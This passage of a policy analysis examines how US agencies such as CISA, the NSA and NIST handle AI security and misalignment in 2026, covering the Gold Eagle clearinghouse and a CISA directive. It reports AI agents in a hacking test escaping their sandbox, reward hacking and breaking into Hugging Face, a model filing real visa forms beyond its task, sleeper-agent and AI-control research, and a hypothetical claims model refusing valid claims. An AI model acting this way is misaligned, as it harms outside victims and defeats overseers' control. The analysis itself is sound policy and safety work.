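Officials also gain power by choosing the trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that such moves could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. Shortly before it introduced Mythos, the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued.

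Some of the proposed remedies would leave the NSA in charge but make its decisions easier to check. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption have long included public thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of hacking ability that lead to a review. A simpler trigger would be the amount of computing used in training, which an earlier federal threshold set at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company can know how much computing it will use before training starts. But De Mooy warns that later training that uses less computing can add abilities without exceeding the threshold, so she would use it only as a first screen.

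Liu wants federally funded research centers to act as outside assessors and NIST to publish the qualifications for trusted partners, but neither proposal would give CISA's director a vote. The research centers don't depend on AI developers for money, but many depend on the Pentagon, so they would be better placed to catch a technical error than to question the NSA's motives.

### The unpublished framework

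The three agencies had until August 1 to finish the test and the voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House said the framework was done but declined to publish it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it also declined to give the metrics or say when companies would begin using the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The White House could therefore have published the rules for access without revealing the test. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

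The White House did tell developers that it would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the whole planet to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The omission is awkward because a check before release matters more for open-weight models, since developers cannot withdraw them or watch how people use them. Officials may have thought that the best open models were still below the threshold, which would justify the omission only until those models reached it.

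Days after Trump signed the order, De Mooy writes, the administration reportedly told CAISI, the government's civilian evaluator, to stop publishing its assessments of models. The reports worried Senator Budd, whose office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raises them alongside the NSA's new powers.

By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) also reported criticism from the nonprofit Protect Democracy. Kosiba had not named the participating companies when he spoke in late August. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organizations with early access to restricted models and found no published criteria for choosing them.

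### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and several technology executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended. They also said they would try to keep AI tools from hacking "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

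The auditors would therefore look at something that the NSA's test does not. A model's skill at hacking does not determine whether it will do only what its users ask or break into a server that nobody told it to touch. The reported terms give CISA no role and do not change the NSA's power to designate models.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Two of the four come from intelligence and the military, and none comes from CISA or Homeland Security. The task force will consult consumers, religious organizations and infrastructure operators, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names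 national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The task force will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). It has 120 days to report, which means early February 2027. The report could matter a good deal to CISA, which is not a named recipient of the voluntary reports on escaped AI agents. But the announcement did not amend the June order, so the NSA's director still decides what is covered, with CISA's director advising.

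Clayton has mostly talked about the race to lead in AI. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to Townhall. After the group's first meeting in mid-October, he told CNBC that the government was also "focused on hardening" digital infrastructure (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*), the part of the work that CISA knows best.

### Directive 26-04

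CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10, well before the order's deadline. The directive changes how civilian agencies decide which security flaws to fix first. Biometric Update called it the clearest enforceable measure for those agencies since the order.

Suppose an agency has two unpatched flaws. One has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 but is on a laboratory computer with no outside connection. The other scores 6.5 but is in the software employees use to log in from home, and criminals are already exploiting it with an automated tool. Under the directive's four tests (exposure, known exploitation, automation and the control an attacker would gain), the agency should fix the login software first, whereas ranking by severity score alone would put the laboratory computer first.

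This is a sensible response, because AI is increasing the number of known flaws much faster than the number of people who can fix them. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. But AI can also turn a minor flaw into a serious one, so an agency may need to rank its flaws again after only a month.

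CISA has no power to punish agencies, so they may not hurry to follow the directive. Most agencies failed to meet the earlier cloud security order on time, which is a discouraging precedent. Private companies do not have to follow the directive, though a hospital or bank could use the same four tests.

### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, opened on July 14, twelve days late. An engineer at a community bank might, for example, use an AI model to find a flaw in a free program that unpacks compressed files.

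1. Intake. The engineer reports the flaw to Gold Eagle, which CISA set up to take reports of flaws found with AI. For flaws found in traditional ways, CISA tells people to keep using the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an older website for reporting flaws.
2. Validation. Gold Eagle's software helps check that the flaw is real and combines duplicates. If 40 people have reported the same flaw, the program's volunteer developers should hear about it once.
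3. Coordination. A report that meets CISA's requirements opens a case in VINCE, ExecutiveGov reported. There the engineer can discuss the repair with the developers and with CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of flaws since 1988.
4. Repair and disclosure. A White House official told CNN that government and industry engineers would "triage, prioritize and fix" the flaws. The remedy then becomes public, and banks that use the program can install it.

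Early accounts differed on whether reports went first to VINCE or to Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* said that reports arrived in VINCE, anonymously if the sender wished, and then went to Gold Eagle. The National Law Review said that Gold Eagle collected the reports and passed selected ones to VINCE, which matches what CISA published in August. CISA has since moved its own reporting to VINCE-NT.

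Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). If the volunteers who maintain a software program are on vacation, engineers can offer them a patch or warn banks that use the program.

### Who can see the unfixed flaws

Between the first step and the last, Gold Eagle holds a description of an unrepaired flaw. The clearinghouse is in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media reported that at launch the administration did not say how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would oversee daily operations.

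Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs VINCE, is a federally funded research center. The National Law Review regards the institute as a deliberate choice of custodian, because such centers must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. But the Department of War sponsors the institute, and the same article lists access to the data and the data's separation from other work among the open questions.

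The order also requires the Treasury to consult the NSA in forming the clearinghouse, which leaves open whether NSA staff can read the reports. The 2015 sharing law limits what agencies may do with reports that qualify for its protection, but it is close to expiring again. The government could reassure the bank's engineer by publishing a list of who has access to the reports and a rule against using reports of unpatched vulnerabilities for offense.

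Hackers may also want the reports. Katie Moussouris, the former Microsoft strategist who now runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a central store of unpatched flaws was a "juicy target". CERT/CC has kept such flaws secret for decades, so the danger is not new, but AI will greatly increase the number it has to protect.

### Gold Eagle's first months

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws. CNN reported that the White House did not name the participating companies, though SC Media expected Anthropic to be among them. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the program would create.

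Moussouris thought Gold Eagle could be useful if it checked findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. She was less hopeful about coordinating the search for flaws, because researchers outside the program will look wherever they like. She also said CERT/CC had too few analysts for a program of this size. If so, reports could wait for weeks or months. *Gold Eagle*, an article from her company, Luta Security, argues that the government and most private organizations still lack the basic processes for handling reports.

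Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought the government could help most by telling people about flaws and what to do about them. The government knows which flaws foreign hackers are likely to use, information a small utility lacks. He doubted anyone would report to Gold Eagle first. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that getting companies to take part could be one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges.

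The sharpest criticism was about the choice of the Treasury. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which helps explain that choice. But Moussouris said researchers and software makers had decades of trust in CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury had neither the mission nor the relationships. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, which sells security for AI-written code, said Congress had already given this job to CISA and the government should restaff the agency. He also thought the private sector was handling the problem well, though his job gives him some interest in that view.

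Private alternatives include IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena, but all of them face the same shortage of people to fix bugs. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* expected volunteer developers to be heavy users of Gold Eagle, because many were already struggling with the bugs that AI finds. In March, the security company Mandiant said patches were arriving an average of seven days after the exploits.

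Gold Eagle could reasonably try to shrink that seven-day gap. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start so that people could later judge whether the program had helped. Officials would also need to track which flaws went through the clearinghouse, because a shorter gap in 2027 might be due as much to Lightwell or Athena as to Gold Eagle.

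## Whether treating AI as software covers misalignment

Gold Eagle handles flaws that someone can describe, reproduce and repair. A model that pursues aims nobody intended may have no such flaw. CISA's usefulness against misalignment therefore depends partly on whether its usual methods work on such a model.

### "AI is a type of software system"

In 2023, CISA officials Lai and Spring set out the agency's view in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They wrote that AI may be very powerful but "remains software all the same", so its makers should protect their customers as other software makers should.

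Lai and Spring argued that AI developers had skipped many established security practices and that the pressure to adopt AI would tempt them to skip more. An attacker who wants to change a model's answers may not need to fool the model if he can break into the server it runs on. They therefore thought that problems peculiar to AI mattered mainly once the rest of the system was secure. They accepted that some would remain, such as altered images that make a car drive incorrectly.

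They wanted developers to use CVE identifiers, list a model's data among its components, and guard against model files that contain malicious code. CISA has since applied the same reasoning to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes red teaming as fitting into "proven software evaluation frameworks".

Lai and Spring did not claim that this would make AI safe in every sense. They left others to work out how to design "safe and fair AI systems", and called Secure by Design a foundation for other safety principles. They defined Secure by Design only as protection against "malicious cyber actors".

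### Six security tools and a model with the wrong aim

Suppose ClaimSort, the imaginary firm whose model sorts insurance claims, wants to shrink its backlog. It retrains the model and rewards it for every file that closes and stays closed. The model learns to tell from the way people write which of them seldom appeal a refusal, and it starts refusing their valid claims. Nobody has attacked ClaimSort, and its servers are working properly.

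Threat modeling means listing who might attack a system, what they want and how they would get in. ClaimSort's list probably includes a dishonest claimant, a competitor and a disgruntled employee, but not the model. Its engineers can add the model and ask what it could do with its access if it meant harm. They would notice that it can refuse anyone, but they would have more trouble predicting whom it would refuse, because a model's motives are much harder to guess than a thief's.

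Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access its job requires. The $1,000 limit on payments, for example, works whether a claimant's hidden text or the model's own training leads it to overpay. But refusing claims is part of the model's job, so least privilege leaves it able to refuse valid ones. ClaimSort could send every refusal to a person, which would protect claimants but bring back much of the backlog.

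ClaimSort's logs would contain every wrongful refusal. But security staff usually search logs for unusual events, such as a login from abroad at 3 a.m., and each refusal would look normal. Only someone who compared thousands of refusals with the rate of appeals would see the pattern. Some developers also record the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. That could reveal the model's aim directly, provided the written reasoning reflects what drives its decisions.

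Flaw catalogs help least in this case, because the problem is in a model that only ClaimSort trained. If the free model ClaimSort started from had the same tendency, a CVE entry could warn other firms. But the entry would have to describe a behavior that appears only in some uses, and there might be no repaired version to recommend.

Engineers cannot patch the model by correcting a line of code. They can go back to the version from before the retraining, as the 2023 joint guidelines suggest, and this should work because the retraining introduced the bad behavior. It would not help if every earlier version had the same behavior.

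Incident response carries over better. ClaimSort can switch the model off, preserve the records, have people review the refusals and pay the claimants it wronged. As with a break-in, its responders need to know who has the authority to shut the model down. But they have no alarm for this kind of failure, so they might first learn of it when a claimant's relative writes to complain.

### How a learned aim differs from a bug

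A programmer can usually say what a program was supposed to do, and a bug is a departure from that. ClaimSort never wrote down what its model should do with each kind of claim. It supplied 200,000 examples and a reward, and the model scored very well on the reward. Some AI developers publish long documents on how their models should behave, which testers can compare the models against. But these documents are written in ordinary language, and people can disagree about what they require in a given case.

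Developers may be unable to remove a behavior cleanly even when everyone agrees it is wrong. In an experiment published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior, and some training meant to expose it taught models to hide it better. Because the researchers introduced the behavior on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often such behavior arises by accident, but it does show that retraining is a much less certain fix than a patch.

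Testing is difficult because a model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone having intended it. Ordinary software can also recognize a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that cleaned their exhaust properly only when they detected an emissions test, but engineers had written that code, and investigators could find it. In 2025, researchers trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding facts a user needed. For one of them, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models seemed aware that they were being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

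ClaimSort's problem comes from its reward for closed files. The component list that Lai and Spring recommend would show which claims the model was trained on, but not that the reward favored refusing people who don't appeal. To prevent the problem from returning, ClaimSort has to change how it trains.

Security specialists have raised similar objections about flaws that attackers exploit. The NCSC warned in December 2025 against treating prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection. Programmers can keep commands and user input apart in a database query, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and has no reliable way to separate them. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* argues more broadly that models are harder to evaluate than traditional software because they are probabilistic and sensitive to context. It also quotes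 Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, who still wants reviews of AI models to draw on CISA's secure-by-design principles. The specialists mostly object to relying on the old methods alone.

### The model as an untrusted insider

A company can assume that an AI model might mean harm and restrict its access so that it could do little damage. A bank protects itself from dishonest tellers in the same way, without needing to know which of them are thieves. It limits how much cash each teller can hand out, requires two people to open the vault and counts the money every evening.

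This is the best argument for applying CISA's methods to misalignment, because it avoids most of the difficulties with learned aims. ClaimSort would not need a full account of what its model should do, only a list of things it must never be able to do. It would matter less whether the model behaved well only in tests, since the limits would be designed for the worst case. The May 2026 guidance on AI agents, which CISA co-sealed, is close to this view. As quoted by TinyFish, a software vendor, it tells organizations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and to prioritize containing damage over efficiency.

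Some safety researchers have developed the idea further into what Redwood Research, a nonprofit, calls AI control. In early experiments, Redwood's researchers ran a security exercise with a strong model as the attacker. They told it to hide flaws in the programs it wrote, then tested whether a weaker but more trusted model and a little human review could catch them.

Critics can answer that an AI model is an unusual kind of insider. A teller fears prison, needs sleep and would have trouble recruiting the whole branch. A model has none of these limits, and a company may run thousands of copies. Companies also buy AI agents for what they can access, so every restriction removes some of the benefit. The wrongful refusals at ClaimSort were also within the model's permissions.

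The most serious objection is that access controls are themselves software, with flaws that a skilled model can find. Containment would then become less effective as models grow more capable and need it more. Redwood's researchers also expect control to fail against systems far more capable than people. Supporters can reply that control only has to work until developers learn how to train models with better aims.

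### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skill, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. The same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, who had spent six days at OpenAI.

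The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to use that vulnerability to break in. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a set of machines meant to have no direct internet access, and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the agents' full skill. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and no model has ever solved 198 of them.

AI agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave notes for each other on a shared server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce a passing answer, but believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

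The agents looked for private data at Hugging Face that might show how the scorer worked. They reached the internet through flaws in the shared server and used passwords and access tokens that other people had exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private collections of code.

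Much of this supports CISA's position. Isolated agents should not have been able to reach the internet through a shared server, whatever their aims, and OpenAI had warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged odd activity, and responders traced it to the test and to agents using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The cybersecurity research firm IANS wrote in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that OpenAI's report exposed significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. OpenAI now estimates, with hindsight, that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

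The events of the next few days are the best evidence on the other side. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it, blocked the flaws and told the server's maker about the vulnerability. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. Early on July 8 agents reached the internet by another route, and that day they built a new message board out of folder names. The repairs had closed one route, but the agents were still trying to pass impossible tasks.

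A supporter of the insider approach could rightly say that no bank would put a teller back to work two days after he copied the vault keys. But to apply that rule, OpenAI would first have had to see the agents as the culprits, and it handled the episode mainly as a compromised server. The company concluded that such behavior does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is now adding a misalignment procedure to its incident response plan, with rules on who may pause a model.

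### What each investigator would write down

An incident responder and a misalignment researcher would keep quite different records of the same week.

| | Incident responder | Misalignment researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Flaws in the shared server, exposed credentials, an open route to the internet | Impossible tasks, great persistence, training that had rewarded similar shortcuts |
| Main evidence | Logs, accounts, altered files | The agents' messages and written reasoning |
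| Extent | Systems entered and data copied | How many agents joined, and whether they knew it was out of bounds |
| Remedy | Close the flaws, replace credentials, rebuild servers | Withdraw the model, change its tasks and rewards, test it again |

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help check the first kind of record, and invited METR and Redwood to help with the second.

The responders were thorough once they realized what had happened. On July 20 they disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. One of the server flaws that the agents exploited received a CVE identifier, which helps the product's other users, but the CVE catalog has no comparable entry for the model's readiness to exploit the flaw.

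To explain that readiness, OpenAI searched records of earlier training. One agent, asked to recreate a program without seeing it, got access to the hidden original, copied it and earned a reward. Another had to put a particular time on a social media post. The site didn't allow this, so the agent took full control of its machine and changed its clock. Cheating and probing of this kind became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model. Training had therefore been strengthening the habits behind the incident, which fits poorly with OpenAI's description of it as an "outlier scenario".

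METR examined why agents joined in. Their instructions limited them to the specified vulnerability, and their reasoning showed they knew the attack was out of scope. They took part because they expected it to help the group's research on cheating and were inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. It had the same kind of access as the others, so a record of permissions could not explain why it behaved better.

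In their reports, OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR says they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. A responder could close the case without knowing which explanation is right, but a researcher would need to know, because hiding the answers better would solve the problem only if OpenAI is right.

METR's method of grading such incidents is closer to a severity score than anything in the flaw catalogs. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots them by overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and by deceptiveness, meaning the steps it took to avoid detection. The Hugging Face attack would rank high on overreach, though its deceptiveness is less clear. About 7 percent of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified some entries, but only in small trials aimed at the automated scorer, and neither report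 found much sign that agents were trying to fool people. OpenAI has also published a framework for disclosing misalignment, with six reports of problematic behavior, according to SecurityWeek.

OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not examine how training produced the behavior or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators admitted that they had considered how their wording might affect companies' willingness to let researchers in again. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. That model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. One of them, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot".

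Others thought that talk of rogue AI excused OpenAI too easily. In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. He is right, and people also decided to restart the tests on July 7. But METR's findings contradict his other claim, that the system had followed its instructions.

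### CISA's part

CISA, the NSA and the national cyber director's office did not immediately respond to requests for comment when OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on July 21, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). In the same report, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security said that AI laboratories and government evaluators needed ways to contain escaped models, monitor them and tell the victims, and added, "None exist today." The Cyber Safety Review Board, which might have investigated, had lost its members 18 months earlier.

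CISA's main contribution was a set of practices for training and testing AI agents, which it published with NIST and the NSA in October. Some of the advice, as Johnson described it, addresses what went wrong at OpenAI. The agencies advise companies to have a policy on when to shut down a model or a test, and to have senior executives decide whether to pause or restart one after hearing the risks. At OpenAI in June, the staff on call made that decision. The agencies also advise testers to search their systems for places where agents could leave notes for each other.

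By signing that document, CISA acknowledged that some incidents can happen without an attacker, which its 2023 definition of Secure by Design did not allow for. Most of the remedies are still controls on access, monitoring and shutdown. They would have made the break-in much less likely but would not have reduced the model's tendency to cheat.

### Two institutes that dropped the word "safety"

Governments had already tried treating AI safety as a security issue. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons or to commit cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,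 which would look at "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and at the dangers of using rivals' AI systems.

Both institutes kept working on risks that involve an attacker and dropped or played down bias. The British institute also kept studying loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. The American center's announcement did not mention misalignment. In the month after that announcement, though, a White House plan called for research on controlling AI systems.

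Safety groups adjusted their language. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, urged the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST to strengthen tests of models' "reliability" and "governability" in its 2025 memorandum *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*. An officer with no interest in AI safety may still want to know whether a weapon will follow instructions.

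The new names are imperfect evidence about security as a way of thinking, because politics also influenced them. The Trump administration associated "safety" with censorship, and Britain wanted good relations with Washington. But the American case suggests that misalignment counts as a security problem when it leads models to break into systems. The center, renamed again in 2026, wrote the October practices on escaped agents with two other bodies after models hacked real organizations. Neither the center's founding announcement nor the October practices would clearly cover a model like ClaimSort's, which quietly refuses valid claims but doesn't break into anything.

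## Three requests a safety advocate could bring to CISA

CISA already takes reports of cyberattacks and advises companies that ask for help, but it has no power over what an AI developer sells. An advocate who approached the agency in December 2026 could make two requests that build on its existing work: a channel for reporting models that act outside their authorized scope, and help protecting model weights from theft. CISA could not grant a third request, a rule that developers hold back a release until the model passes a test for misalignment.

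### Reporting a model that exceeded its instructions

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed visa applications with the US government. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It sent 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

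Suppose Anthropic had taken this report to CISA. No federal law would have required it to, because the CIRCIA reporting rule was not yet in force, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). But CISA's cybersecurity division accepts voluntary reports through an online portal. An employee could have completed the form in about half an hour without creating an account, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026).

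The employee would have struggled with the questions, which since November 9 have covered malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and insider threats, and which use terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' methods. A model that fills in a public form fits none of these categories well, although "insider" comes closest. CISA's analysts compare reports to find attacks that belong to the same campaign, and this report would not have helped them do that.

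NIST's center for testing AI models is a better destination. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), NIST, NSA and CISA's October guidance on escaped agents, counts unauthorized contact with outsiders and unauthorized payments as control incidents even when no hacking occurs, so the visa applications would qualify. Reporting them would be voluntary, and the agencies have left a common severity scale for future work, so each developer decides which incidents are significant.

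The report would not stay with NIST for long under the White House's plan. Its Super Intelligence Force has told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, though the announcement alone does not create a legal duty. It assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design the reporting process, Hoefer writes. The Justice Department has also formed an AI task force to work with the White House group, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. A developer's account of how its agent escaped could therefore reach military hackers, who might copy the method, and prosecutors, who might charge the developer. Voluntary reports to CISA can qualify for protection from public disclosure, Mascellino notes, but that protection does not keep them from other federal agencies.

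Even without a new law, CISA could add a question to its reporting form about whether an AI agent acted without instructions, forward reports of such cases to NIST, and publish a list of the agencies that can read them. It has just revised the form, so the question is a modest request. The list is harder because other agencies would have to agree to it.

CISA would probably add most by helping the victims. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, lists about 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one by its Gemini model. The writer benefits if potential victims worry, because his company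 sells security services, but he is right that the October practices are written mainly for developers.

CISA's staff already call organizations to warn them about intruders. If developers agreed to tell CISA within a day whenever an AI agent entered someone else's system, the agency could warn American victims directly and pass foreign cases to its counterparts abroad. These reports would do little to help anyone attack other systems if developers named only the victim and the affected system, and left out the method until the victim had fixed the flaw.

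A state agency is better placed to hear about a model that deceives its developer. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report certain incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The visa applications would not meet that standard. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

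### Protecting model weights

An AI developer could ask CISA's cybersecurity division or a regional adviser to scan its internet-facing systems and assess its defenses. This request falls within CISA's existing power to help owners of critical infrastructure, because the Department of Homeland Security, through CISA, is already the lead agency for the information technology sector.

It would then have to do the expensive work itself. Suppose a small developer has two terabytes of weights and limits the servers that hold them to sending out 10 gigabytes a day. That is enough for about two million ordinary text answers, but a thief who took over the servers would need 200 days to copy the weights. The limit would also provide some protection against misalignment, because it would slow a model that tried to copy itself. The October practices tell developers to watch for channels through which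 agents could do this.

CISA could recommend such a limit, but it has no special knowledge of how to stop a foreign intelligence service. The NSA knows more about how such services break in, and the FBI investigates spies among a company's staff. A developer that worries about the most capable thieves needs their help, but working closely with the NSA would reveal how the developer's systems are arranged to an agency that attacks other systems. An advocate could ask CISA to collect warnings from the NSA and pass them on to the developer, so that the developer doesn't have to give the NSA access to its systems.

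Fewer people would read the results of a CISA assessment than a report of an actual theft. If the developer wanted the legal protections of the 2015 sharing law, a theft report would normally reach the FBI and the NSA, and the developer would mostly want them to see it.

The likely result is basic help, perhaps after a wait, from an agency that has lost many of its advisers. A report described in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) goes further and proposes making AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency, to give the industry access to more federal services. Developers probably qualify for CISA's help already, so the main gain would be staff and plans devoted to AI, which Congress would have to fund.

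Better protection for weights could reduce race pressure a little, because a developer that pauses to test a model would have less reason to fear that a thief will catch up in the meantime. But in Washington the argument is often about staying ahead. A bipartisan bill would have NIST write guidance against distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, and one sponsor complained that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Protecting weights does not prevent distillation, because the copier doesn't need them. Advocates who want to avoid the race framing can argue instead that nobody can monitor a stolen model or switch it off, whichever country the thief comes from.

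### Holding back a release

CISA has no authority to make a private company delay a model. The June 2026 executive order also bars using its voluntary review of frontier models as a licensing system. That review measures the models' hacking ability, not misalignment.

The closest tool CISA has is a binding operational directive like the one against Kaspersky. CISA could forbid civilian agencies to run an AI agent until its developer published the results of a misalignment evaluation, citing the escapes of summer 2026 as grounds. The directive would work only if federal civilian customers mattered enough to the developer. CISA is unlikely to try this under an administration that dislikes AI regulation. It would more likely send the advocate to NIST's center, which can test a model if the developer agrees but can't stop its release either.

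Somebody would also have to decide what counts as passing. Suppose a model cheats in two of 1,000 test tasks where it could cheat. At that rate, if customers gave it a million similar tasks a day, it would cheat 2,000 times a day. The true rate might be higher, because the model may have recognized the test and behaved better. Whether 2,000 cases a day are tolerable depends on whether the model is booking restaurants or running a power plant, and CISA has no published method for making that judgment.

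A delay could also add to offensive capability, because the NSA might have the model while banks and software makers were still waiting to use it for defense. An advocate should therefore ask for evaluation-only terms during the delay and a way to give defenders access if the evaluation goes well.

Competition makes it hard for a company to accept the request voluntarily, because a competitor may release its own model in the meantime. California law partly addresses this by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. If a developer's framework made a misalignment test a condition of release, the attorney general could enforce that commitment. The developer could drop it later, but would have to publish the change and explain why. No California official can require a developer to make the commitment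 in the first place.

### What others have proposed for Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security has already tried to bring AI developers together to discuss safety. In 2024 then-Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas set up an AI Safety and Security Board whose members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. That November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that urged developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and align them with human values. The board ended in January 2025, the same month the Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members.

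Other ideas remain proposals. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes several bills introduced in November 2026, and MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force* covers a Democratic bill.

| Proposal | What CISA would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CISA Securing AI Task Force Act | Set up an internal task force on AI security and brief Congress twice a year | Back before the House since October 2026 |
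| ROOT CAUSE Act | House a board that investigates major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI | Before the House since November 2026 |
| AI INSIGHT Act | Help civilian agencies find, restrict and shut off AI agents on their networks | Before the House since November 2026 |
| BRIDGE AI Act | Recruit AI specialists from laboratories, universities and companies | Before the House since November 2026 |
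| AI Kill Switch Act | Order developers to slow or shut down dangerous AI systems, on behalf of the secretary | In a House committee since July 2026 |
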